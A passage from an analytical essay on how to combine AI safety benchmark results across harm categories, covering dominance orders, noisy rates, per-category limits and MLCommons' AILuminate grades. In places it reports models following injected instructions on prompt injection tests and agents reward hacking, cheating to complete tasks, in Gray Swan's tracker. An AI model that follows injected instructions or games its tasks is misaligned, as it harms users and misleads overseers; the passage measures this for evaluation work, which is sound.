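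Someone still has to choose the limits. Seth and McGillivray assume that people can agree on a minimum and a maximum, which is easier than agreeing on exact weights but is still a judgment about harms. A weight bound also makes comparable units necessary again. If a milder set of attacks halved every AgentDojo rate, the nine dominance comparisons would not change, but Qwen 3.5 Plus's advantages over Claude Opus 4.6 would fall from 0.52 to 0.27 and the ratio from 2.17 to 1.125, so a bound of 2 would no longer guarantee it first place.

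The division into columns has the same effect. With four columns and a bound of 2, the two prompt injection tests together carry between a third and two thirds of the weight, which rules out a buyer who thinks injection deserves a quarter. Seth and McGillivray also let the limits differ between components, so a publisher could start the two injection tests at half weight each. Qwen 3.5 Plus's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would then hold only up to a bound of 1.125, the same as with the milder attacks (calculated from the published rates). A publisher who uses a weight bound should therefore apply it to kinds of harm, and decide how the tests within each kind share its weight before looking at the results.

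## Partial orders when the scores are noisy

Weight bounds and Pareto dominance both treat the reported unsafe rates as exact, but each rate is estimated from a limited number of test cases. One wrong comparison is enough to break dominance. Suppose model A is safer than model B in every harm category, but sampling error gives the comparison in each category an independent 10% chance of showing the opposite. A would then appear to dominate B 66% of the time with four categories and 28% with twelve.

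Two models may therefore be unranked because each is safer than the other in some category, or because the tests have too few cases to show which is safer. A real trade-off requires deciding which harm matters more, but that decision won't help if the problem is too few test cases, which can only be fixed by adding more.

### Counting separated intervals

The 95% confidence intervals that Li and colleagues printed allow a rough sorting of the 55 pairs. Two models count as separated in a category here if their intervals don't overlap, and a shared endpoint counts as overlap. The table shows how many pairs have separated intervals (counted from the published intervals):

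| | Separated in both directions | Separated in one direction | Not separated in any category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by dominance | – | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Unranked | 13 | 25 | 8 | 46 |

The 13 pairs with separation in both directions are the clearest trade-offs, and all of them involve Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4.20. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 is safer than Qwen 3.5 Plus on ODCV-Bench (0.06–0.20 against 0.26–0.47) but less safe on AgentDojo (0.98–1.00 against 0.43–0.56). More test cases are unlikely to change either result. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 would be a fourteenth pair if their AgentDojo intervals did not touch at 0.98.

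AgentDojo, which has the most cases and the widest spread of rates, is the separated category in 22 of the 25 pairs with separation in one direction. Qwen 3.5 Plus is clearly safer than GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4's only advantage is its lower ODCV-Bench rate, 0.24 against 0.36, and the intervals for those two rates overlap. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 225 runs per model, and ODCV-Bench has 80.

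More data may not be available for the eight pairs with no separation. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.04 to 0.06 on AgentHarm. Confirming that gap would take about 1,900 tasks per model, but AgentHarm has only 110 base tasks, or 440 with variations.

Two of the nine dominance comparisons, Qwen 3.5 Plus over GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.1 over Kimi K2.5, have no category in which the two models' intervals are separated. The other seven are better supported, but the intervals don't show that the dominating model is at least as safe in every category. For example, zero unsafe cases out of 50 on InjecAgent is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 0.07.

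Ranking every pair in which one model has a separated advantage and the other has none would treat an undetected disadvantage as no disadvantage. A category with few test cases could then rarely block a ranking. AgentHarm, for example, could block only rankings that involve Grok 4.20, because its only separated differences involve that model. The rule would rank 32 pairs and leave four models with nothing above them: Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.6. It would be safer to fix the largest acceptable disadvantage in advance, and to rank a pair only if the data rule out anything larger.

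A trade-off between two models also doesn't mean the two harms conflict in general. Across Li and colleagues' models, low rates on AgentDojo tended to go with high rates on ODCV-Bench (a rank correlation of −0.53). The uncorrected p-value was 0.016, but the correlation was not significant after correction for the six pairs of tests they compared.

### Why overlap is a rough test

Requiring confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict for comparing a single pair of rates. If two independent rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors. A direct test of the difference at the 5% level needs a gap of only 2.77 standard errors.

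It also ignores that the models faced the same tasks. McNemar's test accounts for this by counting only the tasks on which two models got different results. It then computes how likely a split at least as lopsided would be if each of those tasks were a coin flip. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 are one of the eight pairs with no separated category. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 failed 2 tasks out of 50 and Kimi K2.5 failed 10. If Kimi K2.5 also failed both of the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed, the models differed on eight tasks, all in GPT-5.4's favor, and the p-value is 0.008. If they had no failures in common, they differed on twelve tasks, ten of them in GPT-5.4's favor, and the p-value is 0.04.

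On AgentDojo, Kimi K2.5 resisted about eight attacks out of 250, while GPT-5.4 resisted at most one. The p-value is also at most 0.04 (calculated from the published rates, assuming both models faced identical tasks). A paired test would therefore show a trade-off between these two models, whereas the intervals leave the comparison undecided.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) shows how to report a comparison between noisy scores. It tested a prompt wrapper meant to make clinical models less overconfident. With the wrapper, Grok 4.3's unsafe overconfidence fell from 12.0% to 5.7%. The study gives the difference its own interval, 2.0 to 10.7 percentage points, and a McNemar p-value of 0.007. An earlier test on a smaller sample had not detected the effect.

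The overlap method's strictness does help when there are many comparisons, and eleven models and four tests give 220. If all the models were equally safe, testing each difference at the 5% level would produce about 11 false differences, while checking whether the intervals overlap would produce about one.

### Dominance over every reasonable utility

Formal methods can do more than sort pairs by overlap. Generalized stochastic dominance, which Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, developed for comparing classifiers, combines several measures with uncertainty about which data sets a benchmark happens to include. The input is a list of scores for each classifier on each data set, plus a statement of which measures have meaningful differences and which only have an order. The method then works as follows:

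1. One list of scores beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.
2. One improvement is at least as large as another if it is at least as large on every measure whose differences are meaningful.
3. A permitted utility function gives every list a value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) that respects both of these orderings.
4. Classifier A dominates classifier B if its average utility over the data sets is at least as high under every permitted utility.

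For $s$ data sets, with $a_k$ and $b_k$ as the two lists of scores on data set $k$, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}u(a_k)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}u(b_k)\quad\text{for every permitted } u.$$

A linear program can check whether classifier A dominates classifier B by finding the permitted utility least favorable to A relative to B. If A still does at least as well as B under that utility, A dominates B. This gives a partial order, and adding another classifier doesn't change any existing comparison. As with Pareto dominance, the classifiers that no other strictly dominates form an undominated front.

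The eleven-model table can illustrate the method if the four tests serve as data sets and the unsafe rate is the only measure. If only the order of the rates is meaningful, the method becomes first-order stochastic dominance, which compares two models' highest rates, their second-highest rates, and so on. Qwen 3.5 Plus has rates of 0.50, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.00, each below the matching rate for Grok 4.20 (0.74, 0.67, 0.40 and 0.02). This method ranks 12 pairs instead of nine, because Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B move above Grok 4.20 (calculated from the published rates). Grok 4.20 then drops out of the undominated front. If the differences between rates are also meaningful, the method essentially becomes a comparison of plain means.

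Both versions require a rate of 0.40 to mean the same thing on every test, and Jansen and colleagues say users must ensure this beforehand. Averaging across harm categories has the same difficulty.

Jansen and colleagues also provide a significance test. It pools the two classifiers' scores, splits them into two groups in every possible way, and repeats the linear program for each split. The observed dominance is significant if the result for the original split exceeds nearly all the others. The null hypothesis includes the case where both classifiers have identical distributions of results. They would have preferred to test directly against the absence of dominance, but found that too difficult to analyze.

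With four tests there are only 70 splits. Comparing every pair of the eleven models in both directions takes 110 comparisons, and after a standard correction for that many, no result from 70 splits can be significant. At least seven tests would be needed (calculated from the significance test's definition). The table therefore has too few tests as well as too few cases per test.

Jansen and colleagues simulated seven classifiers scored on two measures, with ten true dominance relations and 7 to 18 data sets. Without significance testing, their method recovered the true order about as well as average ranks did. With testing, it always did at least as well as requiring a significant rank difference on each measure. They also ran the method on 16 standard classification data sets, scored by accuracy and two other measures of prediction quality. These experiments did not include harm categories.

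### Looking at the worst responses

Safety evaluators often care most about rare, severe failures, which an average can hide. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, address this with second-order stochastic dominance. Their input is a score for every response, with higher scores better. The tail value at risk at level $p$ is the average score of the worst share $p$ of a model's responses:

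$$\text{TVaR}(p)=\frac{1}{p}\int_0^p F^{-1}(t)\,dt,$$

where $F^{-1}(t)$ is the score below which a share $t$ of the responses fall. Model A dominates model B if its tail value is at least as high at every level from the very worst responses up to $p=1$, where the tail value is the ordinary average.

In an invented example, model A scores 0.8 on 20 of 100 responses and 1.0 on the rest. Model B scores 0 on four responses and 1.0 on the rest. Both average 0.96, but the worst 4% of responses average 0.8 for A and 0 for B, so A dominates B. If the test counted every imperfect response as unsafe, A's unsafe rate would be 0.20 and B's would be 0.04.

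This method needs graded scores. When every response is simply safe or unsafe, comparing the tails gives the same order as comparing the unsafe rates, so the method would add nothing to AgentDojo or InjecAgent. ODCV-Bench's severity scores would suit it better, although the theory behind Nitsure and colleagues' significance tests assumes continuous scores.

They applied it to 5,000 samples from a set of instructions, after merging eight automatic measures into one score per response. Flan-T5, an older open model from Google, ranked sixth by mean win rate, which did not reflect how poor its worst responses were. It ranked close to last under the other orderings, including the ones based on ChatGPT's ratings. They also compared models on toxic output and on drifting away from instructions, so of these methods, this one comes closest to having been tested on harm categories.

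Nitsure and colleagues build their final ranking by measuring how far each pair of models violates dominance and averaging those violations over all of a model's rivals. This gives every model a place, even when neither of two models dominates the other. But the order of two models can depend on which others are in the comparison, so the ranking again violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A safety publisher could avoid this by reporting the pairwise comparisons instead.

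### Typical and unusual orders

To measure how typical each partial order of the optimizers was, Rodemann and Blocher used a depth function, which generalizes the idea of a median and gives high values to central orders and low values to outlying ones. It has four steps:

1. Build one partial order of the competitors for each test.
2. For any group of these orders, list every partial order that keeps all the comparisons the group shares and adds none that no member makes. If one order ranks only A above B and another ranks only A above C, the list contains four orders: the two originals, one with both comparisons, and one with neither.
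3. Keep only the groups whose list goes beyond the group itself and can't be assembled from the lists of smaller groups.
4. Calculate an order's depth as the share of these groups whose list contains it, with more weight on orders that several tests produce.

The eight training problems came from DeepOBS, a benchmark suite for optimizers. The most typical order had a depth of 0.65, and the least typical, from the *War and Peace* problem, had a depth of 0.29. That order placed plain gradient descent ahead of Adam and momentum, two methods designed to improve on it. Rodemann and Blocher suspect that the network's older design explains the result, and suggest that a designer interested in modern networks could drop the problem.

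A safety publisher should be slower to drop a category. Depth treats each partial order as exact, so a noisy test with 50 cases can look unusual by chance. Rodemann and Blocher tested the method only on optimization algorithms. Li and colleagues' table has only one measure per test, which gives the method little to work with.

### Finding the front with fewer comparisons

When there is too little data, a publisher can choose where to collect more. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) proposes an algorithm for this in arenas, where people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Each comparison concerns one objective, such as code or mathematics, and the algorithm aims to identify the Pareto front with as few comparisons as possible.

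Their front is slightly larger than the usual one because it excludes a model only if another model is strictly better on every objective. Weak Pareto uses the same strict comparison and ranks no pair in the safety table, so all eleven models would be on this front.

The algorithm estimates each model's average chance of beating a random opponent on each objective. Shan and colleagues prove that these averages order the models on each objective in the same way as the underlying quality scores, so the front is the same. It then repeats these steps:

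1. Compare every undecided model with random opponents on every objective, and update the averages.
2. Calculate a classification gap for each undecided model. If some rival seems to be ahead on every objective, the gap is the rival's smallest lead, taking the rival for which this is largest. If no rival does, the gap measures how safely the model avoids being dominated, and whether it is still needed to classify others.
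3. Settle the model with the largest gap, if that gap is large enough to rule out chance, as on or off the front. Recalculate the gaps and continue.
4. When no remaining gap is large enough, collect about four times as many comparisons per model and objective, which halves the error.

The user sets the error tolerance, such as 5%, and the algorithm returns exactly the right front with at least the remaining probability. The number of comparisons it needs grows roughly as

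$$d\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of objectives, $K$ the number of models and $\Delta_i$ the gap of model $i$. Halving every gap quadruples the cost. Shan and colleagues also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do much better in the worst case.

They tested the algorithm on logs from three real arenas. The largest had 35 models and five objectives, with three models on the Pareto front. The smallest had eight models and nine objectives, with five models on the front. Every method found the right front in all 100 trials on each data set, but the three alternatives needed 1.2 to 301 times as many comparisons as the algorithm. The closest competitor, which fits a statistical model to uniformly chosen comparisons, needed 1.2 to 18 times as many. These trials drew outcomes from the logs and treated the front in the logs as the truth, so they measure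 how many comparisons each method needs and can't show whether the logs rank the models correctly.

The savings come from models that are easy to classify. When Shan and colleagues simulated models that were all equally hard to classify, their algorithm did no better than the same procedure without early removal.

These experiments used task types, search intents and image categories as objectives, not harms. The idea should carry over to harms because the algorithm reduces preferences to averages of yes-or-no outcomes, and an unsafe rate is already such an average. A publisher could stop testing clearly dominated models early and spend the remaining budget on close cases. But the guarantee requires every gap to be above zero, which ties can violate. If ten models score near zero on a test like InjecAgent, the algorithm might never finish.

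### When the judge's wording moves the scores

More test cases reduce sampling error but not judging errors. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the order of few models, and it also shows how far the rewording moved the rates themselves. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench under every set of instructions.

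The instructions varied in whether they had the judge assess each claim separately or the answer as a whole, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings meant to be equivalent. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only the wording within one combination moved it by up to 20.1 points.

The size of the change depended heavily on the harm category:

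| HarmBench category | Requests | Largest change in harmful rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 |

The copyright score probably varies so much because judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful. The harassment score looks perfectly stable only because the judge found no harmful answers under any wording.

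Ordinary confidence intervals don't include the error that comes from the choice of judge prompt. In Li and colleagues' table, this error affects only AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, because the two prompt injection tests are scored by fixed rules. The average swing across the six models in the HarmBench study was 13.4 points. Ten of the eleven models in Li and colleagues' table have AgentHarm rates within 16 points of each other, so a new judge prompt might move those rates by almost as much as they differ. A different test and judge could be more or less sensitive.

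A partial order can account for the wording of the judge's instructions by treating each wording as a column and ranking two models only if no wording reverses their order. In the HarmBench study, this ranks 13 of the 15 pairs of models (calculated from the published rates). It doesn't rank Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the judge, against GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. The study has no human labels, so agreement among the wordings doesn't prove that the judge was right.

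A stricter wording tends to raise all the models' rates together, so their order changes less than the rates do. But it can push a model over a fixed limit. If the limit were 10%, GLM-5 would pass under two of the 12 wordings and fail under the other ten.

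## Reporting every category and setting limits per category

Even the best of the eleven models on AgentDojo follows 40% of the injected instructions, so a model can rank first and still be unacceptable. Deciding whether a model is acceptable requires its result in each harm category and a limit for each.

### Publishing the profile

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, is an example of a profile in practice. Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and publishes a separate report for each of 78 model releases. The tracker's home page shows no merged score.

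Each benchmark keeps its own unit. The chemical weapons result is the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The reward hacking result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each result is clear on its own, but an average of the two would be hard to interpret.

The profiles are incomplete. The chemical weapons benchmark covers 54 models, while the reward hacking benchmark covers only 20. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and its GPT-6.2 Sol has nine. Astra is safer on the three benchmarks that the home page shows for both models, but that doesn't establish Pareto dominance over the full list. A publisher should mark missing results as missing, because averaging only the available results would favor models that weren't tested on the hardest benchmarks.

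A long profile can also look more complete than it is. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed specify the risks they leave out.

### A limit for each category

A set of per-category limits turns a profile into a decision. If $s_{ij}$ is the unsafe rate of model $i$ in category $j$ and $L_j$ is the highest acceptable rate there, the model passes exactly when

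$$s_{ij}\le L_j\quad\text{for every category } j.$$

A low rate in one category can't make up for a high rate in another. The next table applies four invented sets of limits to the eleven models (calculated from Li and colleagues' published rates):

| AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B |
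| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | GPT-OSS-20B |
| 0.10 | no limit | 0.05 | 0.25 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |

Fixed limits satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because a model's verdict depends only on its own rates and the limits, not on which other models are evaluated. They also ensure that if a model passes, every model that dominates it passes too.

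Limits don't require comparable units across categories either. If a milder set of attacks halved every AgentDojo rate, the publisher could halve the AgentDojo limit and every verdict would stay the same. But if nobody noticed that the test had changed and the limit in the first row stayed at 0.60, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would pass as well.

Under the first set of limits, the rule treats Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-OSS-120B as equal because both pass, even though Qwen 3.5 Plus dominates GPT-OSS-120B. It would treat two passing models as equal even if one were strictly safer in every category, so it violates weak Pareto.

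A single run can also decide whether a model passes. Qwen 3.5 Plus, which has the lowest plain average of the eleven models, fails under the second set of limits with 29 misaligned runs out of 80 on ODCV-Bench (a rate of 0.36), and would have passed with 28. A model can also fail even though it does less harm overall than one that passes. With twelve categories and a limit of 0.05 in each, a model with a rate of 0.05 in every category passes, while a model with 0.06 in one category and zero in the other eleven fails.

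Sampling error makes both problems worse. Six models have AgentHarm rates of 0.10 or less, but the confidence interval for each extends to at least 0.13. If the publisher requires the whole interval to be below a limit of 0.10, no model passes. If the publisher accepts the measured rate, some models will pass by luck. Each added category also gives a model that truly meets every limit another chance to fail by bad luck. If such a model has an independent 5% chance of failing each of twelve tests, it fails at least one of them 46% of the time.

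### Where the limits come from

Yu and colleagues' extended formula for risk multiplies the failure rate by how often a kind of request occurs and by the severity of the harm. Turned around, it gives a limit:

$$L_j=\frac{H_j}{p_j v_j},$$

where $H_j$ is the amount of harm per query that the publisher will tolerate in category $j$, $p_j$ is the share of queries in that category, and $v_j$ is the harm done by one unsafe response. In the WildChat data, requests for sexual content are about 119 times as common as requests about self-harm. A publisher who tolerates the same total harm from both should therefore set equal limits only if one unsafe answer about self-harm is about 119 times as bad.

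Setting limits still requires a judgment about severity, but that judgment may be easier to agree on than a full set of weights. People who disagree about how many unsafe answers on harassment are as bad as one on weapons might still agree that a 10% rate of unsafe answers on weapons is too high.

### MLCommons' choice between fixed and relative grades

MLCommons had to choose such cut-offs for its first safety benchmark. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe a trial version that tested 13 anonymized chat models in seven hazard categories. They considered three ways to convert an unsafe rate into a grade on a five-point scale:

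- Fixed cut-offs are easy to understand, but there was little evidence about where to put them. They would probably have to differ by hazard, because some harms, such as the creation of child abuse material, are so severe.
- Decile bins grade a model by its rank among the models tested. They don't reveal how risky a model is, and they penalize a safe model whose rivals are safer still.
- A reference model provides a baseline, and each grade depends on how a system's unsafe rate compares with the baseline rate. The cut-offs then vary by hazard automatically, but someone has to choose the reference.

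Vidgen and colleagues used a fixed line of 0.1% for the lowest risk grade and a reference model for the other four. The first full release, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe, kept this structure with different names and cut-offs. MLCommons gives the same v1.0 scale on its AILuminate page:

| Version 0.5 | Unsafe responses | Version 1.0 | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
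| Low risk | at most 0.1% | Excellent | at most 0.1% |
| Moderate-low | at most half the reference rate | Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Moderate | similar to the reference | Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Moderate-high | 2 to 4 times the reference | Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| High risk | more than 4 times the reference | Poor | at least 3 times the reference |

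The reference model makes the cut-offs vary by hazard, but not according to severity. In version 0.5, the reference rates were 0.9% for child sexual exploitation, 0.7% for non-violent crime and 0.5% for violent crime. The cut-offs for High risk, calculated from these published rates, were 3.6%, 2.8% and 2.0% respectively. Child sexual exploitation, which Vidgen and colleagues had singled out as extremely dangerous, got the loosest limit of the three because the open models used as references did worse on it.

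### How a reference brings back the comparison set

A grade relative to a reference satisfies IIA only while the reference stays the same. In version 1.0, MLCommons builds the reference from the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each hazard and for the overall result, it uses the higher unsafe rate of the two, so the overall reference rate is that of the second-safest accessible system.

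MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, as Very Good. If another small open model appeared with the same results, Gemma's own rate would become the reference rate, and Gemma would drop to Good although none of its answers had changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and regard this as a way of raising the standard. That's a reasonable aim, but it means grades from 2024 and 2026 may not mean the same thing.

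The five bands also have limited room to adjust. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, the cutoff for Very Good, which is half the reference rate, would equal the fixed 0.1% cutoff for Excellent, and no system could be graded Very Good.

Under version 1.0, changing the reference can give two models the same overall grade or different ones, but it can't reverse their order. Under version 0.5 it could, because the overall grade was the lowest of the seven hazard grades. In an invented example, model A has unsafe rates of 1.5% on weapons and 1.3% on hate, and model B has 0.3% and 3.9%. With the published reference rates of 0.3% for weapons and 1.3% for hate, A's overall grade is High risk because it is at five times the reference on weapons, and B's is Moderate-high because it is at three times the reference on hate. With reference rates of 0.5% and 0.9% instead, A would be Moderate-high and B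 would be High risk.

### From the lowest grade to a pooled grade

Vidgen and colleagues used a system's lowest hazard grade as its overall grade to avoid overstating its safety. This works like setting a limit for each category, because a system can reach a given overall grade only if it gets at least that grade in every hazard. Five of their 13 systems were rated High risk overall, but only three of those were High risk in every category.

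Version 1.0 dropped this rule. The overall grade now compares the unsafe rate across all responses with the reference's. Suppose each of the twelve hazards has 1,000 prompts and the reference has an unsafe rate of 1% on each, for a total of 120 unsafe responses. A system with 59 unsafe responses on weapons and none elsewhere would be Poor on weapons, at 5.9 times the reference rate, but Very Good overall. With equal numbers of prompts, the pooled rate is a plain average, so low rates on some hazards can offset a high rate on another, which per-category limits prevent.

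MLCommons takes the higher of the two reference systems' unsafe rates separately for each hazard, so the hazard grades and the overall grade can also disagree. Suppose there are two equally large hazards, and one reference system has unsafe rates of 2% and 0% while the other has 0% and 2%. The reference rate is then 2% for each hazard but only 1% overall, so a system with a 2% rate on both hazards would be Good on each and Fair overall.

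Pooling has two advantages. Ghosh and colleagues count every unsafe response under the hazard of the prompt that produced it, but a prompt about defamation can draw out advice that helps a criminal. The hazard grades then count the failure under the wrong hazard, while the pooled total counts it correctly. The pooled grade is also more stable because it rests on twelve times as many prompts. If each hazard has 1,000 prompts and a reference rate of 1%, a system exactly as safe as the reference has about a 15% chance of getting a grade other than Good on each one. On average, nearly two of its twelve hazard grades would be wrong (calculated from the binomial distribution, treating the reference rate as exact).

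### The fixed line that no system has met

The 0.1% line is the only part of either scale that doesn't depend on other models. MLCommons graded no system Excellent in version 1.0 or in a later test of 39 systems, three of which it graded Very Good for safety. Every grade it reported in these releases was therefore relative to a reference.

A threshold this low is hard to test. MLCommons uses 12,000 private prompts for an official English test. If it divides them evenly, each hazard gets 1,000, and a system can give at most one unsafe response on a hazard and still be rated Excellent for that hazard. Even a system that gives no unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts could have a true unsafe rate of 0.3%.

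The automatic evaluator's errors matter more for a fixed limit than for a relative grade. Ghosh and colleagues designed their evaluator to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. It makes the same kind of error on the reference system, so the errors largely cancel out in a ratio but not in a comparison with 0.1%. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe response in 500, a perfectly safe system would usually fail to meet the 0.1% limit. The version 0.5 evaluator also missed unsafe responses. Human annotators checked 660 responses it had passed and judged 88 unsafe. The sample gave extra weight to less safe systems, but if anywhere near 13% of passed responses are unsafe, a measured rate of 0.1% is almost meaningless.

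Setting fixed limits therefore requires a more accurate evaluator than comparing models does. This seems to explain MLCommons' relative grades better than any principled objection to fixed limits. Fixed limits would be worth reconsidering as evaluators improve.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

AI developers already make decisions domain by domain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of these policies describe capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without stronger protections. Developers use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

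This has the same structure as a per-category limit. A model that crosses a threshold for cyberattacks needs stronger protections regardless of its biological weapons capabilities, and other companies' models don't affect the decision. But the thresholds measure what a model could do, whereas an unsafe rate measures how often it does something harmful. Crossing a threshold also triggers new safeguards rather than a failing verdict. A very capable model with low unsafe rates can therefore cross thresholds that a weak model stays below, even if the weak model complies with most harmful requests.

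The thresholds are often less definite than a limit on the rate of unsafe outputs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk and restore the commitments to pause that it weakened in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

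A numerical threshold would make it harder for a developer to argue that a model has not crossed it, but tying the number to risk is more difficult than choosing one. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm, and the same is true of a capability test score. Qualitative thresholds let experts consider evidence that no test captures, which is an advantage when tests are poor. The other two recommendations matter at least as much, since a precise threshold accomplishes little if crossing it has no consequences or if executives can overrule the finding.

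### The case for one number

Ghosh and colleagues want a single overall grade so that people without technical training can make yes-or-no decisions about releasing a system, buying it or permitting its use. Peter Mattson, one of the benchmark's chairs, said in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the grades are "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

A simple answer is needed, but a pooled grade relative to small open models fits those questions poorly. A system can be Very Good overall and Poor on weapons, and a Good grade shows only that a system is about as safe as the reference. Pass or fail against published limits is just as simple and answers the regulator's question.

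More than one model may pass the limits, so a buyer who needs a single model must still choose. Under the first set of limits in the earlier table, three models pass. Qwen 3.5 Plus dominates GPT-OSS-120B, so the buyer can drop GPT-OSS-120B. Of the other two, Qwen 3.5 Plus does better by 0.02 on AgentHarm and 0.05 on AgentDojo, and GPT-OSS-20B does better by 0.03 on ODCV-Bench. These gaps are small enough that the buyer could reasonably choose on price or usefulness.

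Progress is also easier to follow with one number, and limits can supply it. For each model, divide the unsafe rate in each category by its limit and take the largest result:

$$\max_j \frac{s_{ij}}{L_j}.$$

A model passes when this number is at most 1. Under the same limits, it is 0.90 for Qwen 3.5 Plus, 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B, 1.00 for GPT-OSS-120B and 7.4 for Grok 4.20 (calculated from the published rates). This is the worst-category rule with each category's rate divided by its limit. The rule satisfies IIA, and a developer can lower the number only by improving the category with the highest rate relative to its limit. The drawback is that improvements in other categories don't change the number.

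### What happens when the publisher doesn't merge

If a publisher offers only a profile, journalists may reduce it to a single ranking themselves. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* covered Gray Swan's tracker under a headline about the most honest models. That ranking used only the reward hacking benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate (0.8%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest (62.8%). The article is more careful than its headline, and notes that performance depends on the type of test. It also reports the prompt injection results, where two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), did best.

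Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, drew a different verdict from the same tracker, stating in the headline that open models fared worst. The prompt injection figures in Fakti.bg's article fit this, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (64.7%), both from families of open-weight models, had the highest attack success rates. The reward hacking figures don't, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is not an open model.

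A headline that ranks models by one benchmark makes that category a dictator in Arrow's sense. Publishing an overall score would give journalists something better to quote, but they could still pick a single column. Companies are also tempted to simplify the results. MLCommons lets a company advertise its system's overall grade if it gives details such as the benchmark version and retrieval date. The company may instead link to the results, but the overall grade is much easier to put in an advertisement.

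The strongest objection to profiles is that they leave the merging problem to the reader. A buyer choosing one of eleven models from their profiles still has to order them somehow. If the buyer compares models in pairs by counting which does better in more categories, cycles can appear, just as they can for a publisher.

Part of the answer is that a buyer has an easier problem than a publisher. A buyer can use the rates as well as the rankings, and knows what the model is for. For example, a company whose agent never reads outside text can ignore AgentDojo. The buyer still has to weigh one harm against another, but only for one purpose, while a publisher has to choose weights that suit everyone.

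This answer is much weaker for readers who know little about the tests. Someone who can't tell whether a rate of 0.12 on ODCV-Bench is alarming gains little from the number, and may choose the model with the most low numbers or focus on the most frightening column. The publisher understands the tests better than most readers do, so it seems wrong for it to print a profile and leave all the judgment to others. Limits that the publisher states and defends give inexperienced readers a usable default, and experts can replace them with their own.

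There is little evidence on how readers use the two formats. The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built shows one letter grade above four category grades. In their user study, only 12 of the 21 participants gave a rating of 4 or 5 to the statement about missing evidence, and 12 did so for the statement about not treating an overall score as proof that a company is safe. Every participant saw both formats, so the study can't show which is easier to misread or whether either would improve a decision. A direct test would show some readers only the overall grade and others only the category grades, then ask each group to choose a model for the same described use.
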